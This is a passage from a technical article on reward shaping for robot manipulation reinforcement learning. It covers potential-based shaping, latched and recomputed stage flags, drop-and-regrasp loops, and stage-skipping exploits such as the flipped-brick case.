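Documented cases in robot manipulation are scarce. None of the manipulation studies named so far reports an agent that learned to drop and regrasp an object for a bonus, so the loop in the cube example is a risk derived from arithmetic. The nearest case is in the box-carrying study, where some robots went back to stopping before the goal. The researchers' explanation is that setting the box down brought no immediate reward, so the learning algorithm could do better by avoiding the goal stage and repeatedly exploiting the rewards for approaching it. This is an interpretation of a training curve, and it concerns approaching the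 goal, not dropping the box.

*When LLM Reward Design Fails* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) gives broader evidence from simpler tasks. Language models wrote reward functions for agents in small grid worlds, where an agent might have to find a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. Among the functions written in a single attempt, one of the two most common faults was "reward flooding", where an agent can accumulate shaping reward without completing the task. The paper's automatic check flags an average shaped reward above 0.5 with a success rate below 20%. A stalled agent would also trigger this check, and the paper describes it as a rule of thumb, not proof that the agent is exploiting the reward.

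Published manipulation rewards may rarely produce the drop-and-regrasp loop because so many of them give a bonus for every step the object is grasped. Designers may also fix such loops before publishing.

### Paying for the change in a potential

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, traced well-known failures of this kind to the form of the added reward and identified a form that avoids them. The designer chooses a potential Φ(s), a number that estimates how promising each state is, and adds to the task reward

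$$F(s, a, s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

In the cube example, let Φ be 1 while the fingers hold the cube and 0 otherwise. At γ = 0.99, the robot then receives:

| Step | Added reward |
|---|---|
| Grasping the cube | 0.99 |
| Continuing to hold it | −0.01 |
| Dropping it | −1 |
| Leaving it on the table | 0 |

Adding up these rewards over an episode shows why the loop stops paying. Each state's potential appears twice, once when the agent arrives and once when it leaves, and the discount makes the two cancel:

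$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^t\big(\gamma\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\big) = \gamma^T\Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0)$$

The sum depends only on the first and last states. For a ten-step loop that starts and ends with the cube in the fingers, it is 0.99¹⁰ − 1, or about −0.1, so each loop now brings a small penalty instead of a new bonus.

Holding the cube for the same ten steps also loses 0.1, so potential-based shaping doesn't penalize the loop relative to waiting. Bahrpeyma (2026) makes the related point in the survey *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* that individual steps around a loop can still give a positive reward, but no policy can raise its total by looping. If the potential is bounded, γᵀΦ(s_T) goes to zero as T grows, so the discounted shaping rewards sum to −Φ(s₀) whatever the agent does. The task reward alone therefore determines which behaviour is best.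 Starting with the cube on the table, looping forever now gives a total of 0, and finishing 21 steps later gives about 4.

There is also a proof for individual actions. Let Q(s, a) be the return from taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards. It satisfies the Bellman equation, which says that a state's value equals the next reward plus the discounted value of the next state:

$$Q(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\big[R + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a')\big]$$

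Subtracting Φ(s) from both sides, and adding and subtracting γΦ(s′) on the right, gives

$$Q(s,a) - \Phi(s) = \mathbb{E}\big[R + \gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s) + \gamma \max_{a'}\big(Q(s',a') - \Phi(s')\big)\big]$$

This is the Bellman equation for the shaped task, so the shaped values are Q(s, a) − Φ(s). Because Φ(s) is the same for every action in a state, subtracting it doesn't change which action is best. The same identity holds for any policy, so a policy that is nearly optimal under the shaped reward is also nearly optimal for the original task.

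Ng and colleagues also proved that if the designer knows nothing about how actions change the state, no other form of added reward is guaranteed to leave the optimal policy unchanged. Other rewards can still be safe in particular tasks, but the designer has to show this for each task.

The theorem allows any bounded potential, but the choice affects how fast the agent learns. Klassen notes that if Φ equalled the true value of each state, the shaped values would all be zero and the task would be easy to learn, which suggests using a rough estimate of that value. One of the original experiments did this for a task with stages. An agent on a grid had to visit four numbered flags in order and then reach a goal, and the potential was

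$$\Phi(s) = -\frac{5 - n - 0.5}{5}\, t$$

where n is the number of flags already collected and t is the estimated number of steps the agent would need to go straight to the goal. Each flag raises the potential by a fifth of t. A manipulation reward can use the stage number in the same way, so that moving forward a stage earns a payment and falling back costs about as much.

Wiewiora's *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* showed that a learner that stores a separate value estimate for each state and action makes the same updates whether it receives the shaping reward or starts with its estimates set to Φ. The result doesn't carry over directly to the neural networks that robots use.

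### Where the guarantee stops

The proof needs the leftover term γᵀΦ(s_T) to vanish or to be the same whatever the agent does. Neither is guaranteed in an episode that ends after T steps. *On the Sample Efficiency of Abstractions and Potential-Based Reward Shaping* (2024) points out that the last state depends on the policy, so maximising the shaped return isn't the same as maximising the original return.

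Suppose a designer raises the potential for holding the cube from 1 to 10. If a 50-step episode ends with the cube still in the fingers, and the learning target adds no future value, the agent keeps 0.99⁵⁰ × 10, or about 6. That is more than the finishing bonus of 5, so the agent learns to hold the cube until time runs out.

The standard correction is to set the potential to zero in every final state. The last step then subtracts the potential the agent had accumulated. If Φ is 1 while the fingers hold the cube and letting go completes the stack, the reward at the final step is 5 − 1 = 4. A designer who sees the smaller success reward in the logs might add the 1 back, which would reintroduce the bias.

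*Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping* (2023) shows that if the task gives reward only at the goal, applying the same rule at a time-out gives every attempt that misses the goal the same return. An episode that brings the red cube to within a centimetre of its place has the same return as one that never touches it. A method that compares whole episodes therefore gets no guidance from these failed attempts, though one that updates its value estimates step by step still gets guidance from the rise in potential along the way.

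If the time limit isn't part of the task, Gymnasium's target for time-outs solves the problem without resetting the potential. The value estimate for the shaped task is V(s′) − Φ(s′), so adding it at the cut-off cancels the potential left over from the last step:

$$\gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s) + \gamma\big(V(s') - \Phi(s')\big) = \gamma V(s') - \Phi(s)$$

This works as well as the value estimate is accurate.

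Clipping the negative rewards to zero removes the penalty for dropping the object, which turns the reward back into an entry bonus. The bicycle reward had this fault because it rewarded approaching the goal but did not penalize moving away.

Leaving out γ is a milder error. The plain difference Φ(s′) − Φ(s) equals the correct reward plus (1 − γ)Φ(s′), a small reward for being in s′. With the cube example's potential, this extra term changes the agent's choice between holding and finishing only if the finishing bonus is less than 1.

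A potential can also depend on memory, such as whether the robot has grasped the cube at any time in the episode. *Subgoal-based Reward Shaping to Improve Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning* (2021) extends the proof to potentials that depend on all the states visited so far, because the potentials still cancel. As with other rewards that depend on the past, though, the agent has to observe that memory. In the flag experiment, the state recorded which flags the agent had collected. Bahrpeyma states more generally that the guarantee applies only when the state or history includes whatever the potential depends on.

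The potential may change during training, for example when a designer raises the value of a grasp from 1 to 2. The cancellation still works if each step uses the potential at the time the agent left one state and the potential at the time it arrived at the next. Many algorithms store old steps and reuse them later. Recomputing both terms of a stored step with the new potential gives a valid shaping reward for that potential, but recomputing only the arrival term breaks the cancellation.

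### Remedies and recovery after a drop

Designers can stop the loop by rewarding only the first grasp, penalizing each drop, giving the change in a potential as reward, or ending the episode when the cube falls. The table compares these methods at γ = 0.99, leaving out the completion bonus. Each loop takes ten steps, with the drop five steps after the grasp, and the totals count from the first grasp.

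| Design | Loop forever | Grasp once and hold | Reward for regrasping after an accidental drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bonus for every grasp | 10.5 | 1 | 1 |
| Bonus for the first grasp only | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Bonus for every grasp, charge of 1 for every drop | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| Change in potential | 0 | 0 | 0.99 |
| Episode ends on a drop | 1 | 1 | None possible |

To give a bonus only once, the reward function must record that it has already given it. If the robot then drops the cube, only the later rewards encourage it to pick the cube up again. Wang and colleagues let their reward functions store a few facts for the length of an episode, which is enough for this. They warn that a one-time bonus can still change which route the agent prefers, because it isn't potential-based. *ContactExplorer* (2026), a method for multi-fingered hands, uses a related form of memory, a running maximum of task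 progress, which the next section covers.

Charging for a drop keeps a reward for the regrasp. The charge c has to satisfy

$$c \ge \gamma^m b$$

where b is the grasp bonus and m is the number of steps between the drop and the regrasp. A charge equal to the bonus is always enough.

Much larger penalties can discourage the robot from grasping at all. If it drops the cube after half of its grasps and each drop subtracts 10, the grasp bonus of 1 minus an average penalty of 5 makes a grasp worth about −4 before any later rewards, and an untrained agent may learn to leave the cube alone. Jiang and colleagues use a heavy penalty for their grasping policy, but apply it only during a short test of each grasp rather than to every slip in a long task. After a grasp, they remove the table, push the object downwards for about 0.4 seconds, and subtract 15 at each control step of the test if the hand has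 dropped it.

When the reward is the change in potential, the penalty for a drop automatically matches the bonus for the grasp. Some manipulation rewards use a similar idea without the discount. *Leveraging Contact Forces for Learning to Grasp* (2018) rewards the change in the number of hand parts touching the object, so losing a contact subtracts as much as gaining it added. *Dextrous Tactile In-Hand Manipulation Using a Modular Reinforcement Learning Architecture* (2023) started with explicit rewards for success and penalties for drops, then switched to a reward based on changes in the object's position and orientation. A drop still lowers the reward, because the object moves away from its proper position.

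The most direct way to prevent the loop is to end the episode when the agent drops the block, as in the stacking task of Gudimella and colleagues. The agent then never practises picking up a fallen block, so the trained robot may not be able to recover from a drop. Ending the episode can also fail to prevent the loop if the training code adds an estimated future value at every ending, as Tao's script does. A dropped cube looks much like a cube at the start of an episode, so the estimated value of that state includes the next grasp bonus, and the agent learns as if it could collect the bonus again.

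The box-carrying robots benefited from practice at recovery. When a poor grip made the box slip during training, they learned to try the grasp again. In a test on a real robot, the researchers moved the box mid-task, and the robot followed it, grasped it again and finished the task.

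## Stage flags that stay set versus flags recomputed at every step

If the robot drops the red cube halfway to the green one, its next reward returns to the reach stage only when the program recomputes the grasp flag at every step instead of leaving it set.

### What each design pays after a drop

The table applies both designs to the StackCube reward. ManiSkill recomputes its grasp flag at every step, so the latched column is hypothetical: it shows the same reward with a flag that stays true after the first grasp. The cubes start 20 cm apart, and the red one slips out of the gripper when it is 10 cm up and halfway to the other cube.

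| Situation | Recomputed flag | Latched flag |
|---|---|---|
| Gripper 20 cm from the red cube, before any grasp | 0.48 | 0.48 |
| Carrying the cube, halfway across | 4.48 | 4.48 |
| Cube back on the table, gripper 10 cm above it | 1.08 | 4.51 |
| Gripper down at the cube, fingers open | 2.00 | 4.51 |
| Holding the cube again | 4.51 | 4.51 |
| Cube pushed up against the green one, fingers open | 2.00 | 4.72 |

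With the recomputed flag, dropping the cube lowers the reward by about 3.4 per step, and the reward climbs again as the gripper returns to the cube and closes on it. The agent therefore gets the same guidance for the second grasp as for the first.

With the latched flag, the drop raises the reward slightly, because the cube lands closer to its target than it was in the air. The reward then stays at 4.51 while the gripper goes back down and grasps the cube. An agent can still learn to pick the cube up, since the stages after that give higher rewards, but the reward gives no guidance on the way.

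The last row shows a worse problem with a flag that stays set. After grasping the cube once, the agent can let go and push it along the table with open fingers. This earns 4.72 per step, slightly more than the 4.71 for holding the cube 10 cm up directly above the green one. Pushing is also easier than carrying, and the cube can't fall. With a recomputed flag, the same push earns at most 2. ManiSkill's PickCube task prevents this in the same way, by multiplying the placement term by the current grasp flag at every step.

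Recomputed flags cause a problem when the robot should let go of an object. To throw an object into a bin, the robot has to release it, and a grasp flag turns false at that moment. A reward that depends on the flag then falls and stays low while the object flies towards the bin. Passing an object from one hand to another causes the same drop if the object is briefly in the air.

### Paying only for a new best distance

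In *DexPBT*, Petrenko, Allshire and colleagues (2023) used a latched flag when training simulated arms with four-fingered hands to pick up an object and then hold it at a target position, throw it into a container, or turn it to a required orientation. In some versions, two arms had to pass the object between them. Each attempt has one target, and after a success the program sets a new one. The episode continues until the robot has succeeded 50 times in a row or failed once. Dropping the object and running out of time both count as failures.

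Nearly the same reward serves every task:

$$R = r_{reach} + r_{pick} + r_{targ} - r_{vel}$$

The last term is a penalty for fast joint movement. The reach term is

$$r_{reach} = \alpha_{reach}\,\max(d_{closest} - d,\ 0)$$

where d is the current distance from the hand to the object and d_closest is the smallest distance so far in this attempt. The robot earns something only when it beats that record, and the record then moves to the new distance.

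Suppose the weight is 50 per metre and the hand moves from 40 cm to 10 cm, backs off to 25 cm, and then comes in to 5 cm. The first approach earns 15, and the retreat earns nothing. The second approach earns 2.5, all for the last 5 cm. The total is 17.5, which is 50 times the 35 cm between the start and the best distance. Rewarding every change in distance, as potential-based shaping does apart from the discount, gives the same total but subtracts 7.5 for the retreat.

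A hand that starts 40 cm away can therefore earn at most 20 from this term, whatever path it takes. Hovering near the object earns nothing, so the term gives the agent no reason to stall. ContactExplorer keeps a running maximum of task progress, which is the counterpart for a quantity that rises instead of falling.

The other two terms depend on a lifted flag, written c_lift here:

$$r_{pick} = (1 - c_{lift})\,\alpha_{pick}\,h + r_{picked}$$

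$$r_{targ} = c_{lift}\,\alpha_{targ}\,\max(\hat d_{closest} - \hat d,\ 0) + r_{success}$$

Here h is the object's height above the table. When h first exceeds 15 cm, the flag turns true and the robot receives the bonus r_picked. After that, the height reward stops and the robot receives reward for bringing the object closer to its target than before. In tasks that require an orientation, the distance to the target also depends on the object's rotation, because the program tracks four points on the object and uses the one furthest from its target position.

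The table gives the starting weights. The values in the last column are calculated with distances in metres, the hand starting 40 cm from the object, and the object starting 40 cm from its target.

| Payment | When the robot receives it | Weight | Most it can add in one attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach | The hand beats its closest distance | 50 | 20 |
| Height | Every step until the flag turns true | 20 | Up to 3 per step |
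| Lifted bonus | Once, at 15 cm | 300 | 300 |
| Approach to target | The flag is true and the object beats its closest distance | 200 | 80 |
| Success | The object is within tolerance | 1,000 | 1,000 |

The height reward is the exception to the fixed totals. A robot that holds the object just below 15 cm forever receives almost 3 per step, or a discounted total of almost 300 at the starting discount of 0.99. The bonus for crossing the threshold is also 300, so on these two rewards alone the agent gains almost nothing by crossing. Crossing is still clearly better because it makes the approach rewards available and success easier to reach, but an agent that has never succeeded has little evidence of that. The time limit also makes waiting less valuable.

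Petrenko and colleagues give a reason for withholding the approach reward until the object is lifted. If the height and approach rewards applied together, an agent might slide the object to the edge of the table nearest the target and stop there, because it could drop the object if it tried again to pick it up. At the weights above, sliding the object from 40 cm to 25 cm from the target would earn a reward of 30. With the flag, sliding earns nothing. This is their argument for the design, not a description of an agent they trained.

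A designer who copies the approach term also has to choose when to start recording the closest distance. If recording starts before the lift, sliding the object towards the target leaves less reward for the robot to earn by carrying it.

Every agent trained on this reward, so the experiments don't show how much it contributed. The reward wasn't enough alone, since eight separate training runs on the task of turning an object with one arm all failed to reach the final tolerance of 1 cm. The researchers then used population-based training, which trains several agents at once, replaces the worst 30% with altered copies of the best, and adjusts the reward weights and learning settings as it goes. With 16 or 32 agents and twice as much training for each, the best agent averaged more than 42 successes in a row.

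In one two-arm run, the search raised the lifted bonus from 300 to 414 but the height weight only from 20 to 22.1. At that run's discount of 0.9888, hovering just below the threshold forever would give a total discounted reward of about 296, so the tuned bonus is well above that. The search changed many settings at random, so this may be a coincidence.

### Why the agent has to observe the memory

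Suppose the robot holds the object 12 cm above the table, and the target is 10 cm above the table and 30 cm to the side. If the flag is still false, the robot should lift the object another 3 cm to earn the bonus and unlock the approach reward, but if the flag is already true, it should move sideways at once. An agent that can't observe the flag has to act the same way in both cases.

The value estimate V(s) has the same problem. A bonus of 300 is one short movement away when the flag is false and no longer available when it is true. If the two cases are equally common, an estimate that is the same for both settles near their average, so the bonus alone makes it wrong by up to 150 in either direction. The learning algorithm judges actions using these estimates, so it can treat a sensible lift as a mistake.

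The closest distances have a smaller effect. A hand 20 cm from the object can still gain a reward of 10 from the reach term if it is approaching for the first time, but nothing if it touched the object earlier and backed off.

Petrenko and colleagues include the lifted flag and both closest distances among the 110 numbers that the policy and the value estimate receive as input in one-arm tasks, which makes the reward Markovian again. Their network also has a recurrent layer, which carries information from one step to the next. The network could in principle infer the flag from earlier observations, but it would have to learn to do that as well as the task.

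On a real robot, a program can keep the flag and the distance records in the same way if it can measure the object's position. Petrenko and colleagues propose using privileged state only for the value estimate, as described earlier. If the policy then doesn't receive the flag, the value estimates remain accurate, but the policy still has to choose one action for states that differ only in the flag.

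A designer can also give the policy a single number for the current stage. *Reward Machines for Vision-Based Robotic Manipulation* describes doing this with the state of a reward machine, a formal way to represent such memory, which a later section explains.

### Lifting once and then pushing

The approach reward in Petrenko and colleagues' design has the same loophole as the latched version of StackCube. The robot could lift the object to 15 cm, collect the bonus, drop the object, and then push it along the table towards the target. The flag would still be true, so pushing would earn as much reward as carrying.

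The loophole does less harm here because the approach term has a fixed total. Pushing the object from 40 cm to 20 cm away would earn 40 only once, compared with 1,000 for success. In the latched version of StackCube, the agent would earn 4.72 at every step. At γ = 0.99, in an episode that continues after success, that adds up to a discounted return of 472, or 59% of the 800 for a finished stack.

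Ending the attempt when the robot drops the object closes most of the remaining loophole, because the robot can't then push the object. The rule evidently doesn't cover every return to the table, because the best agent in the run with 32 agents learned to put the object down for certain reorientations, rotate it on the table, pick it up again and move it to its target. This is slower than turning the object in the hand but reduces the risk of dropping it. An agent that can set the object down safely could also push it, but it would gain little by doing so.

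The same behaviour shows an advantage of latched flags. Under the reward's formulas, an agent that puts the object down keeps the reward it has already received and loses only time. It gets no second bonus for picking the object up again, so it gains nothing by repeating the lift. With a recomputed flag in StackCube, the agent would lose at least 2.5 in reward for every step the cube was out of its fingers, so it would avoid putting the cube down unless a large later reward made up for the loss.

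### Meta-World's move to rewards without memory

Meta-World is a collection of 50 simulated tasks for one robot arm, such as opening a drawer or placing an object. It has had two sets of reward functions. *Meta-World+* (McLean, Chatzaroulas and colleagues, 2025) explains why the second set dropped the memory that the first relied on.

The original rewards, known as V1, all derive from one reward for picking up an object and placing it beyond a wall. That reward led the agent through a fixed sequence in which the gripper opened above the object, moved down, closed, rose high enough to clear any wall, moved above the goal and came down. When the gripper closed near the object, the program stored that fact so the gripper would stay closed in later steps. For other tasks, the designers removed the steps that didn't apply.

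These rewards worked reasonably well on some tasks, but on others an agent could optimize the reward without succeeding often. McLean and colleagues don't say how much the stored fact, a latched flag, contributed to this. The flag is not among the 39 numbers that an agent observes in the current release. Those numbers give the gripper's position and opening and the objects' positions and orientations, at the current and previous time steps, plus the goal. An agent can therefore observe that its gripper is nearly closed, but not whether the reward has already moved on to the next stage.

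The second set, V2, has mostly separate functions for the 50 tasks, written with four aims. PPO, the learning algorithm used in ManiSkill's experiments, should be able to reach a high success rate on each task within 20 million steps. The rewards should be "minimally opinionated", meaning that they shouldn't encourage movements the task doesn't require, such as rising to avoid an obstacle. They should also be Markovian and similar in size across tasks.

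Without memory, the reward has to recognize progress from the current state. V2 does this with fuzzy constraints, which are smooth tests like those that reduce flicker. The value of a constraint such as "the gripper holds the object" is 1 when the constraint holds and falls off slowly as the state moves away from it, so the agent still gets some guidance from far away. To require two constraints together, V2 combines their values a and b with the Hamacher product:

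$$H(a,b) = \frac{ab}{a + b - ab}$$

If a is 1, H equals b, so a constraint that holds has no further effect on the reward. If both are 0.5, H is 0.33, compared with 0.25 for ordinary multiplication. The difference grows as more constraints are only partly met. Three constraints at 0.55 give 0.29, while multiplying them gives 0.17. Where either of two conditions is enough, V2 uses a weighted sum. It then multiplies the result by 10.

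Suppose a reward requires both that the robot hold the cube and that the cube be close to its goal, with a value for each condition. While the grip is firm, the grip value is 1, and if the closeness value is 0.6, the reward is 6.0. If the robot drops the cube and the grip value falls to 0.2, the reward falls to about 1.8. It rises again as the gripper closes on the cube, so the drop and the recovery both change the reward without a stored flag.

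PPO reached a success rate of roughly 90% on at least 45 of the 50 tasks after 20 million steps. The remaining tasks did not meet the first aim. McLean and colleagues also say that the rewards still carry significant information about bottleneck states, such as whether the gripper holds the object, but very little about how to avoid obstacles. They found that a maximum reward of 10 per step worked much better than a maximum of 1.

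The same researchers compared the two sets of rewards on agents that learn many tasks at once. On a set of ten tasks, three training methods all did better with V2, and the success rate of one of them, PaCo, rose from 26.2% to 73.6%. The researchers attribute the gain mainly to scale, because V1's reward for placing an object reaches about 1,200 per step while V2's never exceeds 10. V2 also changed the formula and the use of memory, so the comparison is weak evidence about the effect of memory.

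The change also distorted comparisons between methods, because V2 replaced V1 at some point without documentation. One published comparison listed success rates of 88.7% for MOORE, measured with V2, and 71.8% for Soft Modularization, measured with V1. When McLean and colleagues ran both methods with V2, MOORE scored 83.2% and Soft Modularization 84.9%. Meta-World now lets users select either version by name, according to its *Reward Functions* documentation page.

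### A latch that a drop revokes

A designer can also keep a latched flag but turn it off when the robot has clearly lost the object. For the cube task, the rule could be

$$c_{t+1} = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if the cube is more than 15 cm up} \\ 0 & \text{if the robot has dropped the cube} \\ c_t & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The program could count the cube as dropped when it is less than 1 cm above its starting height, more than 5 cm from the gripper and more than 5 cm from its target. Because all three conditions are required, the robot can lower the cube to the table to adjust its grip, or release it at its target, without losing the flag. If the cube slips out halfway and lands on the table, the flag turns off once the gripper is more than 5 cm away.

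This is hysteresis with two different tests instead of two thresholds on one number, so a momentary loss of contact doesn't affect the flag. It needs a second test with its own thresholds, and the agent still has to observe the flag. The drop test can also miss a drop if the robot follows the falling cube down and stays within 5 cm of it. The flag then stays true, and the robot can push the cube as before.

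The designer also has to decide what happens to rewards that the robot has already received. Suppose the cube task used the weights from the reward table, with success ending the episode, and dropping the cube revoked the lift flag, so that the robot could earn the 300 bonus again with each new lift. If a drop and a new lift took 30 steps, repeating this reward cycle forever would be worth about 1,150 at γ = 0.99, compared with about 1,120 for lifting once and finishing 20 steps later.

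As with the grasp bonus, an equal penalty when the flag turns off removes the gain. The recorded closest distance to the target needs similar treatment. If the program keeps the old record, the robot gets no reward for carrying the cube back over the same ground. If the program only resets the record, the robot can return the cube to its starting place and collect the same rewards twice. Resetting the record and subtracting the reward for the lost distance avoids both problems.

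*InterEvolve* (Xu, Bian and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for humanoid robots that stores the current stage and can return to an earlier one. A language model writes a program for each task, and each stage of the program has a reward and a completion condition. The program stays in a stage until the condition holds, then advances, and it doesn't go back merely because the condition stops holding. A program can include a rule for returning to an earlier stage, a minimum time in a stage or a time limit, and it can store facts such as how far an object has moved since the stage began.

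One of these programs rewards the robot for placing a box on a table 65 cm high. The first stage rewards the height of the box while the hands are touching it, and movement towards the target. Once the box is within about 20 cm of its target, the program switches to a second stage, which rewards letting go and keeping still. It has no rule for switching back, so if the box then slid off the table, the program would still reward letting go and keeping still. This seems to matter little in practice, since the programs for lifting a box onto a support succeeded in 92.2% of test attempts.

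A latch that turns on too early is harder to recover from, because every later reward comes from the wrong stage. Xu and colleagues give the language model a record of how long the robot spends in each stage. Their instructions include an example where the first stage lasts 0.66 of 14 seconds because its condition is met almost immediately. The same record would be useful for any latched reward.

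Their system uses the current stage's reward to select a behaviour from a fixed controller rather than to train a policy. The controller can respond to a new stage without observing the stage number, but an agent that learns from a staged reward needs the stage among its observations.

Models that estimate progress from images can also take back credit after a drop, without a hand-written drop test. A later section describes them.

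### Choosing between the designs

Recomputed flags suit stages whose result remains visible in the state, such as a cube in the fingers or an open drawer. If the result is lost, the robot usually has to do the stage again, and a recomputed flag rewards it for repeating the stage. Recomputed flags also need no extra observations. Most of the pick-and-place rewards discussed so far use them, and the main precaution is to keep the robot away from thresholds where the flag flickers.

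A latched flag suits a stage that the robot completes once and is then supposed to leave, such as the grasp before a throw. It is also necessary when the current state doesn't show whether the robot completed the stage, for instance when the robot has to press a spring-return button before picking up the cube. In either case, rewards with a fixed total are safer than rewards at every step, and ending the attempt on a drop is even safer if the robot doesn't need to learn recovery.

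A revocable latch is most useful when drops are common, recovery is part of the task, and the robot sometimes needs to let go on purpose. Two-handed tasks often meet all three conditions. For a short task with one cube, the extra test and bookkeeping are hard to justify.

The choice also affects how designers measure success. ManiSkill's success_once is latched, while its success_at_end is recomputed. A robot that stacks the cube and then knocks it off counts as a success under the first and a failure under the second, so the difference between the two rates is how often the robot succeeds but loses the result by the end of the episode.

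Before training, a designer can test any of these rewards on a scripted attempt where the robot lifts the cube, drops it halfway, picks it up again and finishes. The reward should fall at the drop and rise during the recovery. The discounted total from the drop to the second lift should be no higher than the total for holding the cube over the same steps. A second script, where the robot lifts the cube once and then pushes it to the target, should earn clearly less than a script where the robot carries it there.

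## Skipping a stage, and rewards that allow or forbid it

An agent that lifts the cube once and then pushes it along the table collects a carrying reward without carrying the cube. Stage skipping like this can be a harmless shortcut, an unwanted method that still reaches the goal, or a false success, where a later stage's indicator turns on although the robot has achieved nothing. Each needs a different response from the designer, and only a false success is always a fault in the reward.

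### Shortcuts, unwanted methods and false successes

Pushing is a harmless shortcut when the goal lies on the table. *Details of the Tasks*, the rules of the 2020 Real Robot Challenge, describes a competition in moving a cube. On the first difficulty level, the goal is on the table, and according to the rules pushing is enough. On the second, the goal is in the air, so the robot has to lift the cube. The reward has no grasp or lift term. For the first three levels, it is the negative of the average of the horizontal and vertical errors, each scaled to its expected range. Pushing the cube to the spot below a raised goal removes the horizontal error, but the robot has to lift the cube to remove the vertical error, so the reward needs no rule against pushing.

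An unwanted method passes the success test, but the designer would reject it. RoboVerse's documentation for *stack_cube*, a copy of the two-cube task, describes the job as picking up the red cube and stacking it, but the success conditions cover only the finished stack. The robot could throw the red cube onto the green one and still meet those conditions once the cube settles.

In a false success, the test itself is wrong. *RoboLongR* (Chen, Cao and colleagues, 2026), which trains reward models on robot videos, gives the example of storing an object in a drawer. The robot should open the drawer, put the object in and close it. If it closes an empty drawer, the final image looks like a finished task, and the robot earns any reward based on that image without storing the object.

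The boundary between a shortcut and an unwanted method depends on what the designer wants. In *Specification gaming*, a post on agents that satisfy the letter of an objective but not its purpose, Krakovna places unexpected solutions on a spectrum and sees no objective way to separate good from bad. One example at the good end is a move by the Go program AlphaGo that surprised human experts and proved pivotal in the game.

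### The flipped brick

A well-known false success in manipulation comes from the brick-stacking study of Popov and colleagues. They rewarded grasping with 0.25 per step when the first brick was at least 3 cm above the table, which they described as possible only if the arm is holding the brick. While they were designing the reward, an agent collected it by flipping the brick over instead, because the program measured the height from the wrong reference point on the brick.

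In the original blog version of Krakovna's post, DeepMind (2020) identified that point as the brick's bottom face. Turning the brick upside down raises this face without a grasp. The post also implied that the reward grew with the face's height, and many readers know the story in this form. A reader asked why the agent didn't put the upside-down brick on top of the other one, which would have raised the face further. Krakovna answered that the description was misleading, since the agent received a fixed reward once the face was above 3 cm. Stacking the brick upside down would have been harder and earned no more reward.

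The same mistake is easy to reproduce with the red cube. Suppose a lift test requires a reference point to be 3 cm above the table. If the point is the centre of the bottom face, rolling the cube through half a turn leaves it 4 cm up, and the test stays true even when the gripper is far away. If the point is the cube's centre, rolling the cube never passes the test, because tipping it onto an edge doesn't raise the centre to 3 cm. DeepMind suggests testing more of the outcome by also requiring the top face to be above the bottom face and the bottom face to line up with the top of the other brick. DeepMind acknowledges in its post that designers easily miss one such condition.

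The flip could also be detected from the return. At 0.25 per step, an agent that did nothing else could earn at most 37.5 in a 150-step episode, while policies with an average return above 100 stacked reliably. Popov and colleagues met two other failures while designing the reward. In one, the agent completed the grasping stage but held the brick in a way that made stacking impossible. In the other, the agent didn't stack because the grasp reward stopped before the stacking reward began.

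### What each reward form charges for a skipped stage

Whether an agent learns to skip depends largely on how the reward combines its terms. Suppose the cube task has a reach term a of up to 1, a grasp term of 2 while the fingers hold the cube, and a place term of 4p, where p is 1 − tanh(5d) and d is the cube's distance from its target in metres. With c equal to 1 during a grasp and 0 otherwise, four possible rewards are

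$$
\begin{aligned}
R_{\max} &= \max(a,\ 2c,\ 4p) & R_{\text{sum}} &= a + 2c + 4p \\
R_{\text{gated}} &= a + 2c + c \cdot 4p & R_{\text{product}} &= 7\,a\,c\,p
\end{aligned}
$$

The factor of 7 gives the product the same maximum as the sums.

| Situation | Maximum | Sum | Gated sum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Holding the cube 5.7 cm from its target | 2.90 | 5.90 | 5.90 | 5.07 |
| Cube pushed against the green one, fingers open around it | 2.90 | 3.90 | 1.00 | 0 |
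| Thrown cube in the air 5.7 cm from its target, gripper 20 cm away | 2.90 | 3.14 | 0.24 | 0 |
| Holding the cube in place on the green one | 4.00 | 7.00 | 7.00 | 7.00 |
| Cube at rest on the green one, gripper 20 cm away | 4.00 | 4.24 | 0.24 | 0 |

If the reward is the maximum of the stage terms, an agent that skips the grasp loses nothing, because the place term is the largest whether or not the fingers hold the cube. If the reward is their sum, the agent loses the grasp term, which is 2 per step, and some of the reach term if the gripper is far away. It may still push the cube if pushing is much easier than grasping. Gating removes the place term as well, so a pushed cube earns only the reach reward. If the terms are multiplied, skipping the grasp reduces the whole reward to zero.

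The last row shows that all four rewards are the same whether the robot carried the cube to the green one and released it or threw it there. Both cubes end in the same state, so no reward computed only from the current state can differ between them. The gated sum and the product give the proper release the same low reward as the throw. StackCube avoids penalizing the release because its terms for a cube in place don't depend on an earlier grasp.

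### Throwing the cube in StackCube

StackCube therefore permits a throw but gives much less reward while the cube is in the air. With the cube in the fingers and the target some way off, the reward is about 4.5 per step. After the throw it falls to about 0.5 if the gripper is 20 cm from the cube, and it rises to 8 when the cube has landed and stopped. Compared with carrying the cube, a throw loses about 4 for each step in the air and gains about 3.5 for each step by which it shortens the whole task.

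With γ = 0.99 and an episode that continues after success, a throw that keeps the object in the air for four steps increases the return if it saves at least five steps in total. With γ = 0.8 it never does, however many steps it saves, because the loss comes first and discounting shrinks the later gain. This assumes that every throw succeeds. Misses make throwing less attractive, but they become rarer as the agent improves, so a designer can't count on them to prevent it.

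A flag can rule out the throw. It turns on when the red cube is in place while the fingers still hold it, and the agent can earn the success reward only if the flag has turned on during the episode. Like other latched flags, it has to be among the agent's observations. Requiring only an earlier grasp or lift would not work, because a throw usually involves both.

Another option is to give no reward on steps where the cube moves too fast, which needs no memory. To cover 20 cm and land at the height it left from, a cube needs a speed of at least

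$$v = \sqrt{g\,d} = \sqrt{9.81 \times 0.2} \approx 1.4 \text{ m/s}$$

so a limit of 0.5 metres per second excludes the throw. It would also catch a cube that the robot drops from more than 1.3 cm above the surface. And it reduces the reward only on the few steps when the cube is moving fast, so the designer still has to make that loss larger than what the throw gains.

### Reasons to enforce the order

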